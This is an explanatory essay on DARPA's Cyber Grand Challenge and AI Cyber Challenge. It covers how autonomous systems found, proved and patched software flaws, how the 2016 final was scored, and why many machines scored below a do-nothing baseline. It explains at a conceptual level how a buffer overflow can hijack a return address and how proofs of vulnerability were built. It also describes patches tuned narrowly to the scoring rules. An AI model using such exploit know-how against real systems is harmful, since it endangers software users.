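# DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge as evidence on autonomous cyber defense

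## What the two contests asked machines to do

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were public contests in which computer programs had to find and repair security flaws in other software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense, organized both. CGC ended in 2016 and AIxCC in 2025. Each entrant was a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help while it runs. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a change that repairs it.

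DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 as a machine version of capture the flag, a hacking game in which each team defends its own copies of a set of programs and attacks the other teams' copies. The contest drew more than 100 prospective teams, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a finalist team's account. LegitBS, which ran the human capture-the-flag game at the hacker conference DEF CON, counted 28 teams in the qualifying round of June 2015. Seven reached the final, which lasted almost ten hours in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Mayhem, entered by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize announced in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) banned human assistance "in any cyber reasoning processes, including reverse engineering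 and patch formulation", and an air gap separated the teams from their machines during the final. DARPA wrote on its introductory page, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, that the first generation of such systems would not be able to defend production networks.

The AI Cyber Challenge followed in August 2023, when large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write code, had become widely available. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count 42 entrants, seven of which advanced from the August 2024 semifinal to a final in which their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named Team Atlanta the winner on August 8, 2025. The team, drawn from Georgia Tech,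 Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, won $4 million. DARPA enforced the ban on human help by cutting off every team's access to its cloud account when the round opened, as set out in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). In the memoir *Two-year Recap* (2025), the finalist lkmidas wrote that the worst outcome they could imagine was their system crashing two or three days in, with nobody able to restart it. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) also required finalists to publish their systems as open source, so outsiders can inspect in unusual detail what the machines did.

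Both contests provide evidence on autonomous remediation, in which software repairs a vulnerability, and in the full sense also deploys the repair, without human approval of the individual patch. The value of that evidence depends on how much the systems decided without human input, since people wrote them beforehand and could settle a great deal in advance. It also depends on how often the patches failed, either by leaving the vulnerability open or by breaking something that had worked. The practical question is which repairs, if any, an organization should let a machine install without human review, given this evidence.

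### A missing length check

MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalog of common software weaknesses, contains an example small enough to follow through a whole repair. A program in the language C asks for the user's last name and stores it:

```
char last_name[20];
scanf("%s", last_name);
```

The first line sets aside 20 bytes of memory, one for each character. The second copies in whatever the user types, up to the first space, without checking its length. If the user types "Very_very_long_last_name", which has 24 characters, the extra characters overwrite whatever the program keeps in the neighboring memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. C marks the end of every piece of text with one extra byte, so the longest name that fits has 19 characters.

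How much harm an overflow does depends on what is stored in the adjacent memory. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe an almost identical program in which the four bytes after the name hold the return address, where the computer continues once the current function finishes. If letters from an overlong name overwrite that address, the computer jumps to a meaningless location and the program crashes. An attacker can instead enter a last name whose first 20 bytes are machine instructions and whose next four are the address of those instructions, which makes the computer run the attacker's code.

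### Finding the flaw and proving it

A CRS has to find the missing check itself. The method that takes the least computing power is fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it behave incorrectly. The fuzzer inside Mechanical Phish, the system that Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built, kept every input that made the target program do something new and then mutated it further. Fuzzing would quickly find the flaw in the last-name program, because almost any long input breaks it.

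Fuzzing works poorly when a program requires an exact input. If the program asked for a name only after the user had entered the right four-byte code, a random guess at the code would succeed about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution gets past such checks by treating inputs as unknowns and solving for values that send a program down a chosen path. The tool follows a path and collects the conditions an input must meet to stay on it, as *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains, then passes them to a constraint solver, a program that either produces an input satisfying all of them or finds that none exists. In this example, the conditions would be that the first four bytes equal the code and that the name is longer than the space reserved for it. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) motivates the method with a similar case, a hidden backdoor that random testing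 would be unlikely to find.

Symbolic execution is slow because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches in the program (Stony Brook University fuzzing lecture, 2023). Mechanical Phish therefore left most of the searching to the fuzzer and used symbolic execution to get past checks where the fuzzer was stuck.

The 2025 systems worked on large code bases, using two more tools called harnesses and sanitizers. A harness is a small program that feeds test inputs to one part of a larger code base. For the last-name program, it would pass the fuzzer's bytes straight to the function that stores the name, skipping the menus and network connections around it. A sanitizer is code added to a program to stop it and report an error such as an illegal memory access. Small overflows can otherwise go unnoticed. A 20-character name overflows by a single byte, and the program may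 well keep running unless a sanitizer stops it at that byte.

A successful search produces a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates the vulnerability. Some papers call it a proof of concept (PoC). In the 2025 final, a PoV only had to make the harness crash reliably, and lkmidas lists timeouts and exhausted memory among the crashes that counted, along with sanitizer reports. "Very_very_long_last_name" would have qualified. The 2016 final required something closer to a real attack. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by the contest's organizers, describes two accepted kinds: a crash that put agreed values into the processor's instruction pointer and one other register, or a leak of four bytes from a secret region of memory. An overlong name full of random letters would have failed, because a CRS had to work out which bytes of the name ended up where.

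A PoV also shows that a suspected flaw is real, but the 2025 rules let a system submit a patch without one. Such a no-PoV patch repairs a suspected vulnerability that the system has not shown to be real. Organizers had inserted most of the flaws into the software, although in 2025 a system could also score with a zero-day, a real vulnerability previously unknown to the software's maintainers.

### Patching binaries and patching source code

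Programmers write source code, the readable text in the example above. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. The 2016 systems received only binaries, while the 2025 systems received source code in C and Java from real projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark.

In source code the obvious repair of the last-name program adds two characters:

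```
scanf("%19s", last_name);
```

The program now stops reading after 19 characters and keeps the last byte for the end marker. A 2025 system submitted such a repair as a diff, a short file listing the lines to remove and add. The compiler then built the repaired program from the edited source code, and a programmer could read the change in seconds.

The binary no longer contains the variable's name, and the number 20 survives at most as a distance between two positions in memory. A patching tool first has to work out where each function begins and ends. Inserting the new check in the middle of the program then shifts all the instructions after it, so the tool must correct every address that points to them. This is hard because an address in a binary looks like any other number. If the tool mistakes a plain number for an address and changes it, the patched program computes the wrong result,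 and if it misses an address, the program jumps to the wrong place. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that their tool offered no guarantee against such mistakes. When it failed, they fell back on detours, which overwrite an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere and then jump back. Detours cause errors less often, but they make the program slower and increase its memory use.

DARPA made the 2016 task easier in other ways. The programs were mostly small, used no outside libraries, and ran on DECREE, an operating system written for the contest. DECREE has seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching tool would work on large real programs. A source patch avoids this class of error, but it doesn't ensure that the new code does what the program's users need,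 which is a harder problem.

### Testing and deploying a patch

Before submitting a patch, a CRS can rebuild the program, rerun the PoV to see whether the crash is gone, and run functional tests, which check that the program still does its intended job. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven 2025 finalists used some version of these checks, generating patches until one passed, though one team skipped the functional tests. Price and colleagues explain that a contest needs functional tests because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. In 2016, each target program's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of these tests. In 2025, DARPA used the projects' public tests and added some of its own, and a CRS could not count on being able to run them.

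A patch can pass all three checks and still be wrong. For example, a CRS might repair the last-name program by enlarging the array from 20 bytes to 32. The program builds, "Very_very_long_last_name" now fits, and every test with an ordinary name passes. But the root cause, the missing length check, remains, so a 40-character name still overflows the array. In 2025, DARPA guarded against such narrow repairs by testing each patch against all known PoVs for the same vulnerability, from every team and the organizers. The larger array would fail if any of those PoVs used a name too long for it, but would pass if they all used the same 24-character name.

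The two-character repair has the opposite fault. It removes the overflow but silently cuts off long names. A user who types "Very_very_long_last_name" is recorded as "Very_very_long_last" with no error message, and the remaining "_name" stays in the input queue, where the program may read it as the answer to its next question. A functional test would catch this only if its author included a long name. Turning on a compiler's automatic overflow detection doesn't solve the problem either, because the program then usually shuts down when an overflow occurs, which MITRE still classes as a denial of service.

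Some repairs damage a program more crudely. DARPA gave the example of a double free, a bug in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. Deleting every call to "free", the function that releases memory, fixes the bug but leaves the program unable to release any memory. The guide ruled out such patches.

A semantically correct patch removes the root cause of a vulnerability and leaves intended behavior unchanged, whether or not the available tests could detect a fault. For the last-name program, that might mean allocating as much memory as the name needs, or rejecting an overlong name with a clear message and discarding the whole line. The right choice depends on what the program is for and what other parts of the system do with the name, so it cannot be determined from the code alone.

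The contests differed most in the last step, deployment. In 2016 each CRS ran the target programs on its own networked machine and installed its replacements by itself during the game, while six opponents attacked. Brumley (2018), who led the Mayhem team, writes that the machines also had to learn to leave a program unpatched when the patch would slow it down or break a function. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive describes the network as an isolated test network, so a bad decision could lose points but not harm users. In 2025 a CRS sent its diff to DARPA's server, which applied it to a copy of the code and tested it there. No live service ran the patched program. The 2025 final thus tested repair without deployment on software that people use, whereas the 2016 final tested autonomous remediation through deployment, but on small programs written for the contest.

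## The 2016 final: rules, results and the score of a machine that did nothing

The final ran from 9:00 a.m. to 6:13 p.m. in Las Vegas, according to DARPA's archive, and had 96 rounds. Each round lasted at least four minutes, followed by an unscored break of at least 30 seconds, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). The organizers used 82 custom DECREE programs, usually 15 at a time, and kept each in play for at least 10 rounds.

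Each of the seven machines hosted its own copy of every active program. It could replace its copy with a patched one, filter the network traffic reaching that copy, or attack the rivals' copies with a PoV. Machines uploaded their PoVs to DARPA's servers, which launched each one up to 10 times a round against the chosen rival. An organizer noted in DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) that all seven had made at least one successful attack by round 5.

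### The scoring formula

A machine earned a separate score for each active program in each round, and its final total was the sum of these scores:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how well the machine's copy still worked. Security was 2 if no rival proved a vulnerability in that copy during the round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation rewarded attacks and equaled 1 + x/6, where x was the number of the six rivals whose copies the machine's PoV broke.

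A machine that left a program alone and attacked nobody earned 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 points if no rival broke in, and 1 × 1 × 1 × 100 = 100 if one did. The maximum was 1 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 400, which required the machine's copy of the program to work perfectly and resist every attack while its own PoV succeeded against all six rivals. If the PoV succeeded against only two of the six, the score was about 267.

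Availability could fall to zero, which made the whole score zero, but security could not fall below 1. So an unpatched program that rivals broke into every round still earned half as much as a secure one, while a program disabled by a bad patch earned nothing.

DARPA set availability to the lower of two measurements, one of functions and one of performance. The first was the percentage of network test cases that the program passed. The second depended on whichever resource had grown most. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a guide that let competitors approximate the official measurements, defines the increase in execution time as

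(processor time of the replacement ÷ processor time of the reference program) − 1,

with both times added up over all the tests. It treats file size in the same way, and for memory it averages two such ratios. In the final DARPA also measured elapsed time, to catch network filters that slowed a service down. A replacement could be 5% slower, use 5% more memory and be 20% larger without penalty. Beyond those allowances the score dropped faster than in proportion. Some of the programs used so little memory that one extra page could push availability to zero, Price and colleagues write.

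DARPA did not publish the exact penalty curve beforehand because it feared teams would tune their machines to it. *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, by Team Shellphish (2017), which built Mechanical Phish, describes great uncertainty about how much a slow patch would lower a score. Price and colleagues later agreed that the secrecy had led some competitors to model the measurements wrongly.

### What a patch cost

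Even a perfect patch meant a round of downtime. If a machine uploaded one in round 10, DARPA took the program offline in round 11 and scored it zero, and the patched version started running in round 12. A new network filter carried the same penalty. Price and colleagues explain that the penalty was meant to imitate real operations, where downtime is expensive, and to discourage machines from replacing their programs repeatedly.

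The offline round also gave rivals time to download the patched program and look for flaws in it. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any team exploited a vulnerability that another team's patch had introduced by accident. This is weak evidence that the patches introduced no vulnerabilities, because few machines may have checked for them. Team Shellphish knew of no team that had tried to analyze rivals' patched programs in depth. It considered this too dangerous because the programs could contain code designed to crash or clog analysis tools.

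Under the formula, a machine that patched a program nobody was attacking lost 200 points for the round the program was offline, or up to 400 if the machine was scoring with its own PoV at the time. A successful attack halved the program's score, so the machine lost 100 points a round, or up to 200 if it was scoring with its own PoV. A patch installed in advance therefore had to prevent two rounds of successful attacks to make up for the points lost while the program was offline.

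Attacks were rare, and competitors proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of the 82 programs. A machine that attacked nobody would have lost 16,400 points to downtime by patching all 82 in advance. Doing so would have raised its score only if the patches on those 20 programs prevented more than eight rounds of successful attack apiece and every patch preserved its program's functions and speed.

### The final totals

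Mayhem won by 8,006 points. DARPA confirmed the first two places on the morning after the final but took until August 7 to confirm the third, because a verification team reran the attacks and got results that differed from the official ones. According to the event log, at least part of the difference came from a bug in the verification team's system.

| Place | Machine | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
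| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and University of Virginia) | 262,036 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish (UC Santa Barbara) | 254,452 |
| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu (UC Berkeley and partners) | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | Disekt (University of Georgia) | 236,248 |

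A machine that earned 400 points on every program in every round would have reached 568,800, so the winner got 47% of the maximum.

### The do-nothing baseline

The security researcher fuzyll (2016), who had played a small part in an employer's early work on the contest, used DARPA's published score data to estimate how a machine would have scored if it had patched nothing and attacked nobody. For each program in each round, fuzyll checked whether any machine's PoV had succeeded against any rival's copy. If one had, fuzyll assumed it would also have worked on the idle machine and gave that machine 100 points. Otherwise the idle machine got 200.

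A machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 over the 96 rounds, enough for third place and its $750,000 prize, ahead of five of the seven entrants. Mayhem beat that score by 4.5%, and Xandra beat it by 1.4%.

The baseline is so high because most programs were not successfully attacked in most rounds. Judging by the totals, there were 1,422 combinations of a program and a round, and an idle machine that nobody could break into would have scored 284,400 points across them. The baseline is 25,900 points lower, so successful attacks occurred in 259 of the 1,422 cases, or 18%. A perfect defense could therefore have added at most 25,900 points to the score of a machine that attacked nobody.

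Several rounds in fuzyll's table show active machines falling behind an idle one. In round 0 there were 10 programs and no patch or attack could yet take effect, so all seven machines scored 2,000, the same as the idle baseline. By round 22 there were 15 programs and rivals had working attacks on six of them, so the baseline was 9 × 200 + 6 × 100 = 2,400. Mayhem scored 3,219 in that round through successful attack and defense, while Galactica scored 2,190, below the baseline.

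Round 86 isolates the effect of downtime. Galactica scored 2,433, against a baseline of 2,700. The round-by-round archive in Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* shows Galactica's team replacing two programs. In round 87 both were running again and Galactica scored 2,833. The 400-point increase equals what two idle programs would have earned.

Mechanical Phish did much worse in rounds 40 to 42, scoring 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 against a baseline of 2,900 in each round. Team Shellphish traced the drop to a single patch installed in round 39, after which the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. The machine responded by withdrawing its patches, and each withdrawal took a program offline for another round. The 1,600 points in round 42 equal eight programs at 200 and seven at zero, and Lunge Technology's archive for that round shows a string of replacements by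 Shellphish. Over the three rounds, Mechanical Phish scored 4,892 points less than the baseline, which is more than its final deficit of 4,048.

Rubeus fell 6,314 points behind the baseline in rounds 26 to 29, almost its entire final shortfall of 6,741. It scored 744 in round 27, the lowest result in the table, and Lunge Technology's archive for round 29 shows Rubeus replacing several programs at once. Crspy's losses were more spread out, and it scored below the baseline in about four rounds out of five.

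Mayhem finished 11,542 points ahead of the idle machine and earned 11,452 of those points in rounds 7 to 26. It did not outscore the idle machine in any round from 38 on, and it matched the idle machine's score exactly in every round from 71 to 94, when its attacks had stopped working.

### How firm the baseline is

fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation trusts the organizers' scores, which fuzyll could not fully audit. Outsiders still couldn't do so the following spring, when Stortz (2017), in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, pointed out on a security mailing list that DARPA had not released the code that measured them. The other caveat is that some PoVs may have failed only because every rival had already patched the program. Such a PoV would have worked on an idle machine, but the data record it as a failure, so the true baseline could be lower.

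Team Shellphish made its own estimate under a harsher assumption, counting a program as broken in every round after the first successful attack on any team, even if later attacks failed. The idle machine then scored 255,678 points and still came third, but only 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. This estimate also misses PoVs that teams held back because all their opponents had patched. Team Shellphish doubted there were many, since Mayhem's team had patched only 10 programs, leaving the rest open to attack.

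fuzyll's calculation gives an untouched program a perfect availability score, which DARPA's instruments did not always do. Team Shellphish compared the seven machines' average availability in the first round of each program's life, before any patch could be running. The averages should have been identical, but they ranged from 0.9985 down to 0.9824, the latter for Mechanical Phish. If an idle machine had suffered the lower figure throughout, fuzyll's baseline would drop to about 253,950, just below Mechanical Phish. The error was probably not that persistent, given Mayhem's run of exact scores late in the game. Still, the difference between third and fourth place for the idle machine is about the size of the measurement error.

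The baseline also depends on how weak the attackers were. In the mailing-list post *CGC Wrapup Video*, Nighswander (2017), a member of Mayhem's team, half-jokingly blamed the small number of broken programs on Mayhem's failure during much of the contest. With the other scores held fixed, successful attacks in 41 more cases would have put the idle machine behind Mechanical Phish. Pushing it below last place would have taken 223 more cases, nearly double the number that occurred. Stronger attackers would have hurt the active machines too, so these figures probably understate how robust the baseline is. But an opponent that never patched would have been an easy target and slightly raised its rivals' scores, which neither calculation includes.

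The exact rank is therefore uncertain, but at least four of the seven machines, and probably five, did worse than they would have done by doing nothing.

### Where the points went

A machine could lose points through downtime, through patches that broke or slowed a program, and through successful attacks. The published accounts do not separate these losses for all seven machines. *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017), a set of slides by a member of the Xandra team, comes closest to a full breakdown. It ranks the machines on each factor and compares the points their defenses lost on programs that nobody exploited with the points they gained on those that somebody did.

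| Machine | Security rank | Evaluation rank | Availability rank | Points on never-exploited programs | Points on exploited programs | Net effect of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 6 | 6 | 1 | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | 1 | 4 | 2 | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 2 | 1 | 5 | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 3 | 3 | 4 | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
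| Galactica | 4 | 2 | 6 | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 7 | 7 | 3 | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 5 | 5 | 7 | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

Five of the seven machines lost points by defending. Xandra had the best security score, but its defenses gained it only 1,630 points over the whole game, about 0.6% of its total. Mayhem won the final, ranking first in availability but sixth in both security and evaluation.

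The slides do not show how Davidson calculated these figures, but an independent result supports them. Team Shellphish simulated a Mechanical Phish that attacked as before but never patched. It scored 267,065, 12,613 more than the real machine, which is close to Davidson's figure of 12,146. In Team Shellphish's simulations, attacking gained 11,387 points over doing nothing, but patching lost more points than that.

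The two accounts together give a rough breakdown of the points Mechanical Phish lost. Team Shellphish put the loss from downtime at around 17,000 points, from 107 uploads of replacement programs. Davidson put the loss on programs that nobody exploited at 25,308. Even if all the downtime fell on those programs, about 8,000 points must have been lost to patches that reduced measured availability. Mechanical Phish lost fewer points to successful attacks than to downtime. Team Shellphish counted 68 such attacks. If each halved a 200-point score for one round, the total loss was about 7,000 points, and even if each halved the maximum score of 400, it was 13,600.

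Some of the availability loss came from faulty patches. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs and later withdrew 17 of them (22%), 10 because they had broken the program and seven because they had made it too slow. In tests before the final, on programs from the qualifying round, fewer than 2% of its patches had failed, so the team had dropped functional and performance testing of individual patches. The error rate on familiar programs was therefore a poor predictor of the rate on new ones, even though both sets came from the same contest and ran on the same simplified operating system.

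The causes of other availability losses are harder to determine. Team Shellphish called the collapse in rounds 40 and 41 "cross-talk" between measurements and reported that two other teams had seen it too. Price and colleagues describe similar cases as self-inflicted, because all of a machine's programs shared one host and a flawed replacement that used too much processor time slowed down the others. DARPA had told competitors before the final that contention for shared resources was part of the challenge. Users of a real server would notice the slowdown whatever its cause, so the organizers' view is more relevant to judging autonomous patching. Attacks could also reduce availability. To tie up the victim's processor, one team built PoVs that entered an endless loop after scoring. Price and colleagues did not measure how many points this took from other teams.

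### The 2015 qualifying round

The same idle machine would have scored zero in the qualifying round of June 3, 2015. The entrants had 24 hours to analyze 131 programs, and no machine attacked another's live services. DARPA instead tested each replacement program against PoVs written by the authors of the programs, who knew where the flaws were. A replacement that stopped none of them got a security score of zero, and with it a total of zero for that program. Otherwise the security score was

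1 + (reference + consensus)/2,

where reference was the share of the authors' PoVs that the patch stopped, and consensus was 1 if no competitor's PoV worked against it and 0 if any did. A patch that stopped one of two known attacks and all the competitors' attacks thus scored 1 + (0.5 + 1)/2 = 1.75. DARPA multiplied this by availability, with slightly looser allowances than in the final, and doubled the result if the machine had also supplied a working PoV for the original program.

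These rules show patch quality more directly, because every program faced a known attack and at least 1,000 functional tests. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's machine produced patches that stopped an attack on 94 of the 131 programs. Of those 94 programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 lost some and eight no longer worked, so two in five of the patches did damage. The company ranked fifth among the top 10 teams by number of fully functional patches. It suspected that the damage came from its tool for translating binaries into an editable form.

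Slow patches did even more harm to the score of Trail of Bits' machine. Its own measurements predicted 106 points and second place, but it got 21.36 points and came ninth, missing the final by two places. DARPA measured a median increase of 76% in processor time, while the company's tests had usually shown a negligible increase. Trail of Bits had finished its patching system too late to test it with the official measuring tools, so the machine chose among candidate patches using a faulty estimate of their overhead.

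The qualifying round also made flaws easier to prove, since a simple crash was enough. LegitBS's *Quals Wrapup* (2016) reports that entrants found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs, or about three-quarters. In the final, where a PoV had to take control of a crash or leak secret data, the share was about one-quarter, or 20 programs. Stortz quotes figures from the organizer Chris Eagle showing that at least five of those 20 were exploited through flaws that the programs' authors had not intended.

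fuzyll defends the decision to drop the authors' PoVs from the final. Generic protections, which make a whole class of attacks harder without finding the flaw, already existed, and DARPA wanted machines that understood a specific flaw well enough to repair it. A PoV demonstrates that understanding. When only rivals' attacks count, the machines that score consistently are those with both a patch and a proof. On this view, the idle machine's good result reflects how hard the problem was and how incomplete the systems were, rather than a badly designed game.

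The argument explains why DARPA rewarded attacks, but it overstates how strongly the final pushed machines toward specific repairs. The organizers had padded the small programs with unneeded data and computation so that minor changes would not ruin their performance scores. Price and colleagues write that teams could remove this padding and add generic protections with little loss in performance score.

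The organizers left out the authors' PoVs because they expected machines to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, and a PoV written for the original program would then probably fail for trivial reasons. In hindsight, Price and colleagues thought including them might have given teams more reason to defend their programs and shown more of the patching ability seen in 2015. Without them, a team lost 200 points for correctly patching a program that nobody attacked, even if the patch removed a serious flaw.

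## How Mayhem and its rivals patched programs and decided what to deploy

Machines in the 2016 final had to produce working patches and also decide whether each was worth deploying, because installing one took the program offline for a round. The top three finishers, Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish, found flaws in much the same way. They differed more in how they patched programs, and most in when they installed the patches.

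### From a crash to a proof of vulnerability

Mayhem began as a research tool at Carnegie Mellon University. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) describes a version that backed every bug it reported with a working exploit. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports running Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs but produced only 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command shell. That gap mattered in the final because teams earned nothing for a crash alone.

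The contest version of Mayhem first translated each binary into a simplified form that analysis tools could process, then ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side. Fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Brumley warns that these percentages count only the last step, and that symbolic execution often reached a promising part of a program from which the fuzzer then found the bug. Mayhem also searched around each crash, since one bug often has others nearby.

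Xandra got many of its starting inputs from the network traffic that DARPA let each machine record. Some programs gave every user a random code to repeat back, so a recorded session failed when replayed. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, by a member of the Xandra team, explains that Xandra looked for text that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but not in the program's new output. Xandra then replaced that text with pieces of the new output until the replay got further into the program.

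To turn a crash into a PoV, Mechanical Phish replayed the crashing input with every byte treated as an unknown. For a program like the last-name example, it found that bytes 21 to 24 ended up in the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. It then used a constraint solver to find an input that put the required value there. The PoV and DARPA's server negotiated that value only when the attack began, so Team Shellphish included a small constraint solver in every PoV to finish the calculation during the attack.

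Mechanical Phish did all this without identifying the bug's root cause. It only needed to know which registers and memory the input controlled when the program crashed. This weakens fuzyll's argument that a PoV demonstrates an understanding of the flaw. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because a stray check in its code made it skip every target consisting of several binaries.

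### Hardening and targeted repair

A machine could protect a program by hardening it with generic protections or by making a targeted patch, which changes the code where a known bug occurs.

Mayhem hardened programs and patched specific bugs. Its hardening included stack canaries and control-flow integrity. Stack canaries are marker values that an overflow overwrites before it reaches the return address, so the program can detect the overflow and stop. Control-flow integrity checks where the program may jump. When Mayhem found a bug, it added safety checks at that point in the code. A poster by Musca (2016), *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, describes two ways Mayhem rewrote binaries: hot patching, which worked like a detour, and recompilation, which rebuilt the program while preserving its control flow.

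Mayhem started generating its own regression tests as soon as a binary arrived. It replayed them on each rewritten version to check that the program still behaved as before and ran about as fast. It usually had several candidate patches for a program and used these measurements to choose among them. The tests could reveal damage only to functions that the generated inputs exercised.

Mechanical Phish relied on hardening alone. Team Shellphish had planned targeted patches but did not finish them, because it lacked the people and feared replacing the same program too many times. One of the main protections combined a function's return address with a random number when the function started, then reversed the operation just before the function ended. An attacker who overwrote the address with a chosen value would therefore send the program to an unpredictable location.

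This protection would not add the missing length check to the last-name program. An overlong name would still overwrite memory and probably crash the program, but the attacker could no longer choose where the program jumped. Under the rules of the final, that made the program secure against this kind of PoV. The patch was not semantically correct, because the root cause remained and any user could still crash the program.

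Another protection stopped a program from transmitting any four consecutive bytes of the secret memory region that PoVs tried to read. Such a transmission was exactly what DARPA scored as a leak, and the protection covered no other data.

Team Shellphish also gave up some security for speed. Mechanical Phish did not scramble return addresses in any function that more than five others called. The team assumed that such functions were standard utilities that were unlikely to contain bugs, and that protecting them would slow the program too much. The machine tried to build three patched versions of each target and preferred the fastest, although that version was the most likely to have lost functionality. Before submitting a patch, it checked only whether the program crashed on a few fixed inputs, such as a single letter or a blank line.

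Xandra combined general protections with targeted patches. One of its protections placed a one-byte marker after each call instruction. Before returning from a function, the program checked that the return destination began with this marker and shut down if it did not. To save time, Xandra left out the check where it could prove a jump safe. Davidson's diagram of the system shows the bug-finding tools passing confirmed crash locations to the patching tool. This is an example of the interplay between offense and defense that Nguyen-Tuong (2018) describes in *Xandra*.

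Davidson reports that a rival got past Xandra's defenses only once, on one program in one round. Team Shellphish counted 61 successful attacks on Xandra's programs. If both figures are right, the other 60 hit programs that had no defense running yet. Xandra's patches were therefore good at stopping the attacks they faced, and most of its losses came from installing them too late or not at all.

Many of these protections stop an attack by shutting the program down. The 2015 qualifying round encouraged an extreme form of this because it counted any crash, but not a deliberate exit, as a vulnerability. Team Shellphish examined the published patches and found that at least one qualifying team had replaced crashing instructions with a command to exit.

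### Mayhem's deployment rule

Brumley says that if a patch added about 5% overhead, the most DARPA allowed without penalty, Mayhem might keep the original program "unless we thought someone was attacking us". Alex Rebert, the team's captain, told Vamosi that the best policy would be to see one round ahead and patch only the programs that rivals were about to exploit. He was speaking in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast episode from Mayhem's own company.

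Mayhem had to estimate that from indirect signs. If it found a bug within seconds of receiving a program, rivals would probably find it too, so patching made sense. DARPA also told each machine when its own copy of a program had crashed. A crash meant that somebody had found a bug, though not necessarily that they could exploit it.

An example shows what was at stake. A program stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. Suppose a machine submits a patch in the second of these, so that the program is offline in the third and runs patched for the last 14. Suppose also that the patch stops every attack, that it lowers availability to 0.97, and that the machine has no PoV of its own for this program. The patched program then earns

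14 × 200 × 0.97 = 2,716 points.

If no rival ever breaks in, the original program would have earned 15 × 200 = 3,000 points over the same 15 rounds, so patching costs 284. If rivals break into the original in 11 of those rounds, about the average rate for programs that anyone exploited, it earns 4 × 200 + 11 × 100 = 1,900, and patching gains 816. With q as the probability that rivals will exploit the program, the expected gain from patching is

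816q − 284(1 − q) = 1,100q − 284,

which is positive when q is above 26%.

At the final's rate of 24%, patching every program would have lost about 16 points per program, close to breaking even. The benefit came from using q to choose which programs to patch. Patching had an expected gain of 596 points if Mayhem found an exploit in seconds and estimated q at 80%, but an expected loss of 229 points if a long search found nothing and q was 5%.

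A patch with perfect availability was worth installing when q was above 18%, but one that reduced availability to 0.90 was worth it only when q was above 44%. This is why Mayhem's designers treated a few percent of overhead as a reason to leave a known bug in place.

The rule seems to have worked. By Davidson's figures, Mayhem lost too little on programs that nobody exploited to have patched more than two of them. At least 8 of its 10 patches therefore went to programs that some machine exploited, although that machine may sometimes have been Mayhem itself.

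Mayhem also tried to trick rival systems into deploying patches. When it found an input that crashed a program but could not turn that input into an exploit, it sent the input anyway. Rebert's team hoped that rivals would detect the crash, install a patch and lose a round to downtime. It is unclear how often this worked, but the same trick could work outside a contest. If software patches and restarts a service whenever the service crashes, an attacker can cause downtime even with crashes that can't be turned into exploits.

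### When Mechanical Phish and Xandra patched

Team Shellphish considered four policies: never patching, patching a program after a rival exploited it, patching a program after Shellphish itself attacked it, and always patching. Its system, Mechanical Phish, could not reliably detect when a rival had exploited one of the team's programs, because the crash signals were ambiguous and replaying recorded traffic was difficult. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that a few hours before the final, the team decided to always patch.

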